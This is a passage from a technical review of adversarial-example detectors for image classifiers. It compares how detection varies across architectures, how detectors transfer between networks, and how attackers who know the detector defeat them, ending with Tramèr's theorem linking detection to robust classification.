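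The claim about detection comes from a second measurement, made only on EfficientNetB0. Simplifying clean images lowered accuracy by 8 to 45 percentage points, depending on the method, while almost no attacked image regained its correct label. Mukta and colleagues call the difference between these two figures the detection signal and give its average as 24.1 points, although the rows of their table average 22.9. They propose using feature squeezing's δ and flagging images with a large change.

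The output may have changed even if the correct label was not restored. For example, an attack might make a network label a goldfinch as a toucan with a probability of 0.9, and blurring might change the label to lorikeet with a probability of 0.8. The image counts as a failed recovery, but δ is at least 1.4 and the detector would probably flag it. EfficientNetB0 chooses among a thousand classes, so its output can change in many ways without becoming correct. Mukta and colleagues do not report δ for either group of images.

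If the attacked outputs did stay the same, clean images would show large changes and attacked images small ones, so the proposed rule would mostly flag clean images. The paper describes this pattern as a detection opportunity, but using it would require flagging small values of δ.

A simpler detector, which flags an image if simplification changes its label, shows how little the data determine. For a detector with only two possible outcomes,

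ROC-AUC = ½(1 + TPR − FPR)

All the clean images had the correct label at first, so the fall in accuracy equals the share whose label changed, which is the false positive rate of a detector that flags label changes. The strongest median filter changed 44.8 percent of clean labels, so the ROC-AUC would be 0.28 if no attacked label changed and 0.78 if all of them did. Six-bit brightness changed 10.8 percent, which gives a range of 0.45 to 0.95. The experiment cannot show where in these ranges the detector would fall. The full δ could do better or worse than label changes, but Mukta and colleagues report no ROC-AUC for it and leave that analysis to future work.

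The comparison with ResNet-50 is even weaker, because the study does not measure how simplification affects clean images on that network. The results it does report favour ResNet-50. Restoring an image's original label means changing the label the attack produced, so four-bit brightness changed the labels of at least 52 percent of the successful attacks on ResNet-50. The corresponding minimum for EfficientNetB0 is only 0.2 percent. Mumcu and Yilmaz's results show that attacked outputs can also be more stable than clean ones on ResNet-50, so this pattern is not limited to depthwise-separable networks.

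Some of the measurements suggest that the networks did not receive comparable inputs. Mukta and colleagues measured image change by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which falls as the change grows. For EfficientNetB0 it was 4.56 decibels at every ε, equivalent to a typical pixel change of 59 percent of the full brightness range. They attribute this figure to the network's internal scaling and exclude it from their analysis of image quality. But if the attacked images themselves had the wrong scale, the network would misclassify nearly all of them at any ε, and blurring would not restore the correct labels. They observed this pattern, with an attack success rate of at least 99.4 percent at every ε, and their study does not rule out wrongly scaled images as the cause.

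The other two networks may also have faced different perturbations. The PSNR for ResNet-50 at ε = 0.05 is the same as for MobileNetV2 at ε = 0.1, which implies that the same ε changed pixels about twice as much on ResNet-50. Surprisingly, attacks made on either of these networks fooled the other 100 percent of the time, even at ε = 0.001, where direct attacks succeeded only 94.2 and 90.8 percent of the time. In tests by Mahmood and colleagues, fewer than 90 percent of attacks transferred between two ordinary ResNets, even though the perturbation limit was at least 60 times as large. A mismatch in input scaling could cause errors like these even without a perturbation.

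Even if the recovery rates are correct, they are weak evidence about depthwise-separable convolutions. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0 both use these convolutions, but their rates differ by 25 percentage points, almost as much as the 26 points between ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. Mukta and colleagues suggest that EfficientNetB0's channel-rescaling step may explain its lower rate, but they did not test a version without it.

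### Isolating the effect of architecture

The most direct test would change one part of a network. An experimenter could replace the three-by-three convolutions in a ResNet-50 with depthwise-separable ones, widen the layers until the two versions had similar accuracy, and train both the same way. If attacks on the modified ResNet were easier to detect than attacks on the original, the type of convolution would be a plausible cause.

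The experiment would need the controls described earlier for images, pixel scale and attack budget. The class-score study shows that matching success rates does not replace those controls. The experiment would also need several attacks, since the difference between ResNet-50 and VGG-16 did not appear when PGD was the only attack used.

The detector also needs to be equally well fitted to each network. The experimenter could choose layers by a fixed rule, such as taking those at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the network's depth, or by a rule that uses clean validation images, as in U-CAN. The experimenter could also reduce the features to the same number for every network, train prediction networks of the same size, and try the same number of settings on each. Testing at least two kinds of detector would show whether a ranking depends on the method, as it did for DNR with and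 without U-CAN. ROC-AUC values below 0.5 should stay as they are, because reversing them separately for each network would hide a change in direction.

A comparison should test every architecture on every dataset, with repeated training runs for each combination. None of these studies reports how much detection varies between runs. If the ROC-AUC had a standard deviation of 0.02 across runs, the difference between two five-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.013. A gap of 0.03, like the one between DeiT and Inception V3 on ImageNet, would be barely distinguishable from chance.

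## Experiments that move a detector to another network

The experiments in the previous section used a separate detector for each network. An operator who replaces a classifier may prefer to keep the existing detector, because building another takes labelled images, new attacks and training time. How well the old detector works with the new classifier depends largely on whether the detector uses the classifier's internal features.

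### Why feature-based detectors fail on a new network

The simplest problem in moving a detector is that networks can produce different numbers of channels. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 both have four stages, which produce 64, 128, 256 and 512 channels, so a detector built for one can accept features from the other. MobileNetV2 has 24, 32, 96 and 1,280 channels at roughly comparable points, so the same detector needs a conversion step before it can use them.

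Features of the right size can still have the wrong scale. Normalising them corrects the scale but doesn't solve the harder problem that a feature's position in the list has no fixed meaning.

Suppose a network computes two features for each image, and a detector scores the image by subtracting the second feature from the first. A clean image has features (1, 3) and scores −2, while its attacked version has features (3, 1) and scores 2. A second network computes the same features in the opposite order, with its last-layer weights swapped to match. Both networks give every image the same logits, so they have the same decision boundary and the same adversarial examples. But on the second network, the same detector gives the clean image a score of 2 and the attacked image a score of −2. If every pair of clean and attacked images scored this way, the ROC-AUC would fall from 1 to 0.

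Real networks can differ by more than a swap of features, since each feature of one may correspond to a mixture of many features of the other. Two ResNet-18s trained from different random initializations would normally differ in this way. A feature-based detector can therefore fail on a new network even if the architecture is the same.

### How GraphRectify adapts a detector

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's GraphRectify keeps part of the original detector and trains an adapter between it and the new network. The original detector takes the outputs of four stages of a classifier, ordered from shallow to deep. For each stage, it averages each channel over the whole image, and a small trained layer (a projection) converts the averages into a vector of 128 values. The four vectors become the nodes of a graph.

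The strength of the connection between nodes i and j depends on the angle between their vectors:

Aᵢⱼ = [max(0, cos(vᵢ, vⱼ)) + 1(i = j)] / Sᵢ

where Sᵢ is the total that makes row i add up to 1. If the first node has cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 with the other three, its row is 0.71, 0.18, 0.11 and 0. The detector recomputes these strengths for every image, so an attack that disturbs the late stages more than the early ones can change the connections as well as the nodes.

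In each of two rounds, every node combines its vector with an average of all the nodes' vectors, weighted by the connection strengths. The detector then collects 273 numbers: a weighted average of the four final 128-number vectors, the largest value in each position across them, the 16 connection strengths, and one measure of how much connected nodes differ. A small network called the readout turns these numbers into the probability that the image is adversarial. Training uses clean images and adversarial versions of them made with PGD at ε = 8/255, and the classifier's weights stay fixed.

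To move the detector, Vashagh and Razavi-Far freeze the graph and the readout and train new projections for the new network. The projected vectors have the right length but may be arranged differently from those that the graph learned to use. GraphRectify therefore corrects each one with the help of the old network, which processes the same image:

ṽᵢ = vᵢ + 0.1 · tanh(Rᵢ(vᵢ, uᵢ))

where vᵢ is the new network's node, uᵢ is the old network's node at the same stage, and Rᵢ is a small trained network called a rectifier. The tanh function keeps every correction between −0.1 and 0.1. The projection ends with a normalisation that initially gives the 128 values a standard deviation of 1, so the correction can change a typical value by only about a tenth.

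### Reuse, retraining and adaptation compared

Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared GraphRectify with four alternatives. Direct reuse applies the old graph to the new network without training. Training afresh builds a detector of the same design on the new network alone. The other two are reduced versions of GraphRectify, one without rectifiers and one whose rectifiers receive zeros instead of the old network's nodes.

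The study tested five methods against four detector-aware attacks on three datasets (CIFAR-10, STL-10 and SVHN). It covered three moves between networks and five amounts of training data from the new setting, from 1 to 100 percent. With three random seeds, this gives 2,700 results. Direct reuse needs no training data from the new setting, so its 540 results include only 108 distinct measurements. The table gives the mean ROC-AUC.

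| Move | Direct reuse | Trained afresh | No rectifiers | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 to ResNet-34 | 0.444 | 0.855 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| ResNet-34 to ResNet-18 | 0.311 | 0.883 | 0.885 | 0.900 |
| ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2 | 0.141 | 0.781 | 0.717 | 0.850 |
| All | 0.299 | 0.840 | 0.819 | 0.877 |

GraphRectify's ROC-AUC was on average 0.037 higher than that of training afresh, and it was higher for all three seeds. After averaging over seeds, it was higher in 127 of 180 combinations of dataset, move, data fraction and attack. When the detector was moved between the two ResNets, the frozen graph with new projections worked as well as a new graph. On MobileNetV2, it did worse than a new graph unless the rectifiers were added.

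The figures for direct reuse need more caution. Vashagh and Razavi-Far copied the old projections when they moved the detector between ResNets, but MobileNetV2's channels did not match, so its projections kept their random initial values. The 0.141 for MobileNetV2 therefore comes from a trained graph that received randomly mixed features, and is weak evidence about how well the old detector transfers.

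The attacks also lowered the figures for direct reuse. A detector that picks up no relevant signal should have a ROC-AUC of about 0.5 when the attacker ignores it. These attackers followed the detector's gradient to push its scores towards "clean", which can make attacked images score as cleaner than clean ones and put the ROC-AUC below 0.5. The results include no attack aimed only at the classifier, so the effect of mismatched features can't be separated from that of the attacker. Vashagh and Razavi-Far base their main claims on the comparison with training from scratch.

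Two further measurements would help to interpret direct reuse. The ROC-AUC of the original detector on its own network would show how much performance the detector lost in the move. Moving a detector between two ResNet-18s trained with different random seeds would separate the effect of a new architecture from that of any newly trained network.

The column for detectors trained afresh also shows differences between architectures. With the same detector design, images, attacks and budget, the ROC-AUC was 0.883 on ResNet-18, 0.855 on ResNet-34 and 0.781 on MobileNetV2. Mukta and colleagues had claimed that attacks on depthwise-separable networks are easier to detect, but here they were hardest to detect on MobileNetV2, the only network of that type. Differences in the classifiers' accuracy may have contributed, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far report only the average accuracy, 85 percent.

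### When little data is available

With 1 percent of the new data, training from scratch achieved a higher average ROC-AUC than GraphRectify (0.789 against 0.764). Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest that this is too few images to fit the projections and rectifiers reliably. The number of training steps may matter as much as the number of images. Each pass through the data used at most 20 batches of 128 images, and adaptation lasted five passes on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 but 30 on SVHN. The next table adds the approximate number of weight updates under this schedule, assuming that SVHN's optional extra images were not used.

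| Dataset | Share of data | Images | Updates | Trained afresh | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 1% | 91 | 5 | 0.727 | 0.564 |
| STL-10 | 5% | 455 | 20 | 0.802 | 0.758 |
| STL-10 | 10% | 910 | 40 | 0.821 | 0.819 |
| STL-10 | 25% | 2,275 | 90 | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 420 | 20 | 0.867 | 0.826 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2,100 | 85 | 0.910 | 0.933 |
| SVHN | 1% | 700 | 180 | 0.771 | 0.903 |

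GraphRectify was behind in every row with 40 or fewer updates and ahead in every row with 85 or more. It was well ahead on SVHN with 700 images but slightly behind on STL-10 even with 910. Training for longer might therefore help an operator who has few images, although other differences between the datasets could also explain the pattern.

The same schedule prevents a detector from using all the data at the largest fractions. On CIFAR-10, 100 updates cover at most 12,800 images, less than a third of the 42,000 training images. This may be why GraphRectify's average was 0.918 with both 25 and 100 percent of the data.

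### Where GraphRectify's advantage comes from

Reusing the old graph doesn't explain the gain by itself. Both reduced versions kept the frozen graph and averaged 0.819, below the 0.840 for training afresh. The improvement appeared only when the rectifiers also received information about the image from the old network. GraphRectify therefore uses information from two networks, one more than the detector trained afresh. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not compare it with a new detector trained on features from both networks. That comparison would show whether the gain depends on what the old detector learned or whether a second network would help any detector.

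The gradients used in the attacks may also have favoured GraphRectify. During adaptation, the software blocks gradients from flowing back through the old network's nodes, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far also call these nodes "detached" when they describe the finished detector. If the block remained during the attacks, the attacker used only part of GraphRectify's gradient but the full gradient of the detector trained from scratch. They do not specify which gradient they used.

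At a fixed probability threshold of 0.5, GraphRectify classified 70.8 percent of images correctly, compared with 66.5 percent for a detector trained from scratch. If the scores for clean and adversarial images followed normal distributions of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 0.877 would allow an accuracy of about 79 percent at the best threshold. The adapted detector therefore probably needs a new threshold on each network.

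Every new image has to pass through the old network as well as the new one. An operator who replaced ResNet-18 with MobileNetV2 to save computation would lose the saving. Vashagh and Razavi-Far propose training a smaller network to imitate the old one's nodes. They tested only convolutional networks and suggest that a version for vision transformers could use block outputs or class tokens as nodes.

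### USAD and borrowed features

The USAD test of Zhou and colleagues can compare batches using any network that turns images into features. It has no trained detector to move to another network, and its permutation test sets a new threshold when the network changes.

One of the two statistics that USAD combines compares how widely the features spread among clean images and in the batch. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between two of its images, and the statistic is the squared difference between the two spreads. If the average similarity is 0.6 among clean images and 0.8 in the batch, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.2, and the statistic is 0.04. An attack can raise the statistic by making the features either more scattered or more alike.

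The other statistic measures sensitivity to noise. The defender makes 200 copies of each image, adds random noise to each copy with a standard deviation of one brightness step, and records how the copies' features vary together. MMD measures how much these patterns of variation differ between the batch and the reference set. USAD weights the two statistics by how much they vary and how strongly they are correlated on clean data.

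Zhou and colleagues used five attacks at ε = 4/255 on four CIFAR-10 networks, including two WideResNets (with 28 and 70 layers) and a Swin transformer. They tested batches of 50 attacked images using features from ResNet-18 only. The table gives test power, with the MMD test of Gao and colleagues for comparison. The last column comes from separate experiments that used the attacked network's own features.

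| Network attacked | MMD test, AutoAttack | MMD test, PGD | USAD, ResNet-18 features, lowest of five attacks | USAD, own features, lowest of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.995 | 0.562 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| WideResNet-28 | 0.387 | 0.319 | 1.000 | 0.860 |
| WideResNet-70 | 0.398 | 0.199 | 1.000 | 0.956 |
| Swin | 0.365 | 0.403 | 1.000 | – |

USAD flagged every batch, whichever network the attacker had used. The MMD test used the same ResNet-18 features, but its power against AutoAttack fell by more than half when the attack came from another network. A likely reason is that transferred attacks disturb ResNet-18's features in inconsistent directions, which changes their spread more than their average. Small differences in the table mean little, because the last two columns differ slightly for attacks on ResNet-18 even though both are based on the same features. Zhou and colleagues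 also report an MMD power of 0.83 elsewhere for what appear to be the same ResNet-18 and PGD settings.

Attacks on the WideResNets were easier to detect with ResNet-18's features than with the WideResNets' own. For PGD on WideResNet-28, the power of the spread statistic alone was 0.321 with the network's own features and 1.000 with ResNet-18's. An attack may give an image features typical of the wrong class on the network it targets, but less orderly features on other networks. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, a defender could sometimes detect attacks better with a separate network than with the one under attack.

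These results measure how much detection depends on the attacked architecture, but only for one set of features taken from another network, one dataset and batches made up entirely of attacked images. The perfect scores would also hide any differences between targets. Tests with smaller budgets, smaller batches or features from a transformer would be more informative.

At smaller budgets, power did differ widely between ImageNet networks tested on their own features. At ε = 1/255, USAD's power was 1.000 on ViT-B/16 for all five attacks, but on ResNet-50 it ranged from 0.135 for FGSM to 0.748 for AutoAttack. The networks were pretrained, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. Against FGSM on ViT-B/16, the noise statistic had a power of 1.000 at every budget, while the spread statistic's power stayed between 0.53 and 0.81.

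The spread statistic takes about 0.016 seconds per test on CIFAR-10. The noise statistic takes much longer, because the network must process 10,000 noisy copies for a batch of 50 images.

### A detector trained without the classifier

A detector that uses only the image needs no adaptation when the classifier changes, because it does not rely on the classifier's internals. It may still work better for some classifiers than for others, so whether its performance varies has to be measured.

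Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, made an early attempt to measure it. Their detector is a separate network of only three convolutional layers. It reduces each layer's output to an energy, the average absolute value over all channels and positions:

E = (1/chw) Σ |Zᵢⱼₖ|

where c, h and w are the number of channels, the height and the width of the output Z. Training proceeds one layer at a time. It moves the energy of clean images towards 0.1 and that of attacked images towards 0.9 in the first layer, 1.3 in the second and 2.3 in the third. The detector flags an image if its final energy exceeds the 95th percentile of 200 clean images.

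Detectors were trained on attacked images from one network and tested on attacked images from another. The table gives the reported ROC-AUC on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Training attacks made on | Test attacks made on | PGD, ℓ∞ (8/255) | PGD, ℓ2 | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| MobileNetV2 | VGG-16 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
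| ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

These ROC-AUC values appear to describe a single threshold rather than the whole ROC curve, because Moitra and colleagues show them changing with the threshold, and a true ROC-AUC doesn't depend on a threshold. With a threshold that flags 5 percent of clean images, the area can be at most 0.975, which rounds to 0.98. A value of 0.98 therefore implies that the detector caught nearly every attack, 0.83 implies that it caught about 71 percent, and 0.75 implies about 55 percent.

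Under the ℓ∞ limit, the results did not depend on the network. Under the ℓ2 limit, the detector caught nearly all attacks on MobileNetV2 but only about 71 to 75 percent of those on VGG-16, whichever network had supplied its training attacks, so the network under attack mattered more than the training network. Moitra and colleagues describe the detector as agnostic to both, which fits the ℓ∞ results better than the ℓ2 ones. All the networks were convolutional. The table has no results for a detector tested on the same network that supplied its training attacks, so it is unknown how much detection drops when the detector is moved to another network.

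The detector did no better than chance on FAB, an attack that makes very small changes (ROC-AUC of 0.5). It flagged almost all images with plain Gaussian noise, which Moitra and colleagues count as a success because the noise often caused errors. The same sensitivity could cause false alarms on grainy photographs. Their detector has about 5,900 weights, compared with 64,000 to 525,000 for most of the alternatives they list. Adding it to a VGG-19 classifier lowered the share of clean images that were both accepted and correctly labelled from 59 to 56 percent.

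### CLIP as a detector

In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) present A⁴D, a detector that uses a large pretrained model, CLIP, instead of a small specialised one. CLIP represents images and captions as vectors in the same space. They found that even faint perturbations shift an image's vector, and that the shift grows with the attack budget.

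A⁴D measures the cosine similarity between an image and ten captions, including "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels". It first computes these similarities for 200 clean images and records each caption's mean and standard deviation. Principal component analysis then finds the weighted sum of the standardised similarities that varies most among the clean images. The same weighted sum gives the detection score for a new image.

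For example, suppose clean images have mean similarities of 0.20 and 0.18 to two captions, with standard deviations of 0.01 and 0.02. A new image with similarities of 0.22 and 0.19 has standardised values of 2 and 0.5. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.6, its score is 1.9.

Krakover and colleagues tested A⁴D on attacks against four classifiers: three convolutional networks and one transformer, DeiT-Small. The table gives ROC-AUC on Tiny-ImageNet, with ε = 8/255 for the attacks that take a perturbation budget.

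| Attacked classifier | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.780 | 0.776 | 0.936 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.947 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.963 | 0.863 | 0.856 | 0.956 | 0.933 |
| DeiT-Small | 0.992 | 0.982 | 0.984 | 0.978 | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.978 | 0.925 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.979 | 0.832 | 0.628 | 0.635 | 0.982 | 0.850 |

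A⁴D needs no information from the classifier, but its performance depended on which classifier the attacker had targeted. The gap was largest for the Carlini-Wagner attack, with a ROC-AUC of 0.863 on ResNet-34 and 0.628 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. If the scores for clean and adversarial inputs followed normal distributions of equal variance, the detector would catch 46 percent of attacks on ResNet-34 and 12 percent on ConvNeXt-Tiny at a false positive rate of 5 percent. Both networks are convolutional, and the result for the transformer fell between theirs, so whether the classifier is a convolutional network or a transformer does not explain the difference.

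Krakover and colleagues attribute the weaker results on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner to the shape of the perturbations, which follow the edges in the image and look less like noise. They measured the correlation between perturbations and edges on DeiT-Small. These attacks also search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so perturbation size could matter just as much. Perturbation lengths for each classifier would help separate the two explanations and might also explain why ConvNeXt-Tiny was the hardest case.

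Because A⁴D does not use the classifier's features, its performance varies less between classifiers than that of a Mahalanobis detector. Without AutoAttack, which was missing for two of the classifiers, the Mahalanobis detector's average ranged from 0.64 on DeiT-Small to 0.89 on ConvNeXt-Tiny, even though Krakover and colleagues tuned it for each attack. A⁴D's average ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, but it did worse than the Mahalanobis detector on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Whether a detector generalises to a new attack can also depend on the classifier. When the Mahalanobis detector was not tuned for each attack, its ROC-AUC on PGD was 0.13 on ResNet-34 and 0.98 on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

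Krakover and colleagues call the method zero-shot because computing the scores requires no attacked images, but they did use some to design it. They chose the captions by hand based on performance on validation data, and found that "An image with noise" worked but "A noisy image" was useless. They also used attacks on DeiT-Small to compare ways of combining the similarities. All eight values from that comparison reappear in the main results for DeiT-Small, so those results do not come from independent test images. The results for the other classifiers are a fairer test of how the similarities are combined.

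Reversing the sign of every weight in a principal component gives an equally valid component, so the clean images alone do not determine whether high or low scores are suspicious. To decide, an operator would need a few attacked images or a rule, such as treating greater similarity to the captions as suspicious.

On an RTX 3090 graphics card, A⁴D takes 0.0091 seconds per image. It doesn't need to run the protected classifier, but if that classifier is small, CLIP may account for most of the defender's computation.

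### Comparing the predictions of two networks

Some detectors use the protected network's predictions but not its features. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) described disagreement between networks as a sign of attack. *Prediction Inconsistency Helps Achieve Generalizable Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Han, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares the protected classifier with an auxiliary one. An image is suspicious if, for example, the protected classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 and the auxiliary gives it only 0.05.

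A detector that compares a classifier's predictions with those of an auxiliary network can accept any new classifier with the same classes, but its accuracy depends on the pair of networks. Replacing the classifier changes how often the two networks disagree on clean images, so the operator has to reset the threshold. It also changes how often an attack fools both networks. The transfer rates reported by Mahmood and colleagues imply that comparing labels would detect at least 76 percent of attacks on ResNet-50 when the auxiliary is ViT-B/16, but the guaranteed minimum is only 13 percent when it is ResNet-152.

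An experiment with other vision tasks suggests the opposite. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the output of an object detector, which draws boxes around objects, with that of a segmentation model, which outlines them. When both models had similar architectures, such as a ResNet-50 backbone in each, clean and attacked images had clearly separate consistency scores. When a ResNet-50 object detector was paired with a Swin-based segmentation model, the scores overlapped more and the ROC-AUC was relatively low, particularly for attacks on the Swin model.

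Differences in how often the networks disagree on clean images may explain the contrast. Mahmood and colleagues used only images that both networks classified correctly, so the networks never disagreed on a clean image. In ordinary use, two models with different architectures may disagree often. Suppose disagreement scores for similar models are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and with means of 1 on clean images and 3 on attacked ones. The ROC-AUC is then 0.92. If models with different architectures have means of 4 and 6 and a standard deviation of 2, the attack raises the mean score by the same amount, but the ROC-AUC is only 0.76. The segmentation models also differed in more than their backbones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using a transformer.

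This approach requires running each image through the auxiliary network as well as the protected one. A small auxiliary network reduces the extra computation, but it may make more mistakes on clean images and so raise more false alarms.

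## Tests against attackers who know the detector

A standard attack searches for an image that fools the classifier, and any change in the detection score is a side effect. The perturbation budget usually allows many images that the classifier mislabels, and their detection scores can differ widely. An attacker who knows the detector can search for the ones it accepts. An ordinary test therefore measures the gap between clean and attacked scores only for the images that one attack produced, and others may be harder to detect.

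Testing against attackers who know the detector can reverse a comparison between networks. Suppose a detector flags scores above 2, and a standard attack produces average scores of 4 on one network and 3 on another. The attack looks easier to detect on the first network. But if the lowest score among mislabelled images within the budget is typically 0.5 on the first network and 2.5 on the second, an attacker who knows the detector can usually evade it only on the first.

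### Static and dynamic adversaries

*On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (Metzen, Genewein and colleagues, 2017) distinguished two kinds of attacker. A static adversary has access to the classifier but not the detector, while a dynamic adversary has access to both and tries to fool them at once. The paper's detector was a small convolutional network that branched off from one layer of a 32-layer ResNet and was trained to distinguish clean from attacked CIFAR-10 images by their features at that layer.

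The detector worked best at a middle layer for FGSM and its iterative versions, and at a later layer for DeepFool. At the middle layer, the features were already fairly abstract but still had full spatial resolution. An experimenter who chooses the layer using one attack may therefore underestimate how well the detector could recognise another.

The detector correctly classified more than 80 percent of an equal mixture of clean and attacked images for every attack by a static adversary that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 30 percent. A dynamic adversary that could change each pixel value by only one brightness step brought the detector's accuracy close to chance while keeping the classifier's accuracy below 30 percent.

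Metzen and colleagues then trained a detector against dynamic adversaries, generating new attacks as the detector changed. Its accuracy stayed above 70 percent however the attacker balanced fooling the classifier against fooling the detector. A detector with 70 percent accuracy could, for example, catch half of the attacks and wrongly flag a tenth of the clean images.

They also fitted a detector to VGG-16, using ten ImageNet classes, but tested it only against static adversaries. Its accuracy was at least 85 percent in every case except an iterative ℓ2 attack with a small budget, where it was no better than chance. Yet a detector trained on the same attack with a larger budget recognised the small perturbations with 78 percent accuracy, so they were detectable and the failure was in the training. A low score on one architecture could likewise be due to poor training of the detector.

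### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker did not know a detector was present, the second knew its type but not its parameters, and the third knew everything about it. Even against the first attacker, six of the detectors were much less effective than their developers had believed, because the original tests had used weaker attacks. The third attacker could evade all ten, and on CIFAR-10 it could do so with changes too small for a person to see.

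An informed attacker allowed to make large enough changes nearly always succeeds, so Carlini and Wagner measured how much each detector increased the average ℓ2 length of the perturbation. The table gives four of their results. Bayesian uncertainty is the measure described earlier, computed by switching off units at random.

| Detector | Dataset | Length without detector | Length with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
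| Network trained on images (Gong and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Kernel density (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Bayesian uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Network trained on features (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

Carlini and Wagner considered Bayesian uncertainty the only one of the ten detectors they had not completely broken. Evading it on CIFAR-10 required perturbations about five times as long, although they remained imperceptible. The result for Metzen and colleagues' detector applies to the version trained on static attacks. Keeping that detector's parameters secret would not have helped much, since 84 percent of the images that evaded one copy also evaded another trained on different data.

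The quality of the attack mattered as much as the attacker's knowledge. When Carlini and Wagner first attacked the Bayesian uncertainty detector with an informed attack, it still caught 60 percent of the images. A better-designed attack then succeeded 98 percent of the time against the same detector. The dispute over local intrinsic dimensionality was also about whether an attack had failed because the detector was strong or because the attack was weak. An informed attack that happens to suit one network better than another could create a false ranking of architectures.

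### Results that depend on a simple dataset

Several detectors that worked on MNIST failed on CIFAR-10. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel had proposed a detector based on principal component analysis, which describes each image as a weighted sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The last patterns had much larger weights in attacked MNIST digits than in clean ones. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the borders of the images, where pixels are almost always exactly zero in clean digits but often slightly positive in attacked ones. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border, and the detector found no difference between clean and attacked photographs.

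On MNIST, kernel density estimation increased the perturbation an attacker needed more than any other detector tested, but on CIFAR-10 it tended to give adversarial images higher density scores than the original images. Carlini and Wagner therefore advise against testing a detector on MNIST alone.

Another of the ten proposals helped one architecture but not another. Bhagoji and colleagues limited the classifier's input to the patterns that vary most. On a fully connected MNIST network, keeping only the first 25 patterns nearly tripled the perturbation an attacker needed, but an unprotected convolutional network was still harder to fool. Carlini and Wagner applied the same restriction to a convolutional network and found no improvement.

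### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Breaking individual detectors cannot show whether a new one will also fail. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general result that relates detection to robust classification, a better-studied problem. A detector that is robust to every perturbation of size up to ε can be turned into a classifier that is robust to every perturbation of size up to ε/2, although this classifier may be extremely slow.

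In the theorem, "detector" means the whole system, which either labels an image or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image x if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every input within distance ε of x. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error, so a system can't be robust by rejecting everything.

The new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on the input. If the detector accepts the input, the classifier uses the detector's label.
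2. If the detector rejects the input, the classifier searches all inputs within distance ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label.
3. If there is no such input, the classifier guesses.

Suppose the detector is robust on x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the new point, its label is correct, because the point lies within ε of x. If the detector rejects the point, the search must succeed, because x is within ε/2 of the point and the detector accepts x. Any other input the search finds is also within ε/2 of the attacked point, so it lies within ε of x. Since the detector accepts that input, its label is also correct.

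The new classifier is therefore right on every image where the detector is robust. If the detector is robust on 90 percent of images at ε = 8/255, the classifier is robust on at least 90 percent at ε = 4/255. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect.

The converse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust within ε/2, a defender can build a slow detector that rejects an input whenever the classifier labels some input within ε/2 of it differently. Suppose an attacker moves x by up to ε and the detector accepts the result with a wrong label. The classifier then gives that wrong label to every point within ε/2 of the attacked image, including the point halfway back to x. But the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier is not robust on x. Unlike the first construction, this detector may also reject clean images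 on which the classifier is accurate but not robust.

The first construction is impractical for a deep network because it has to check every input around an image. Its value as evidence depends on whether a slow robust classifier would be as surprising as a fast one. Tramèr argues that it would, because researchers know of no way to make a trained network more robust by using more computation when it classifies an image. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks can already resist attacks on all their training images, which suggests that a lack of data limits them more than a lack of computation. The argument rests on current knowledge, so a future method could overturn it.

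### Using the theorem to judge a claim

The proof treats the detector as a black box, so it holds for convolutional networks, transformers and any other architecture. It also holds for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, including ℓ2 and ℓ∞. It does not cover attacks that replace a patch of the image when the size of the attack is measured by the number of adjacent pixels changed, because that measure violates the inequality.

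To test a published result, Tramèr adds up the ways in which the system can fail:

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − (classifier error + false positive rate + share of attacks missed)

The theorem implies that a classifier exists with at least this accuracy at half the budget. Tramèr compared the implied classifiers for 14 detectors with the best robust classifiers known, treating the attacks in each detector's original test as the worst possible. The claims for 12 of the detectors implied classifiers far better than any known in 2021. The table includes five of the 14.

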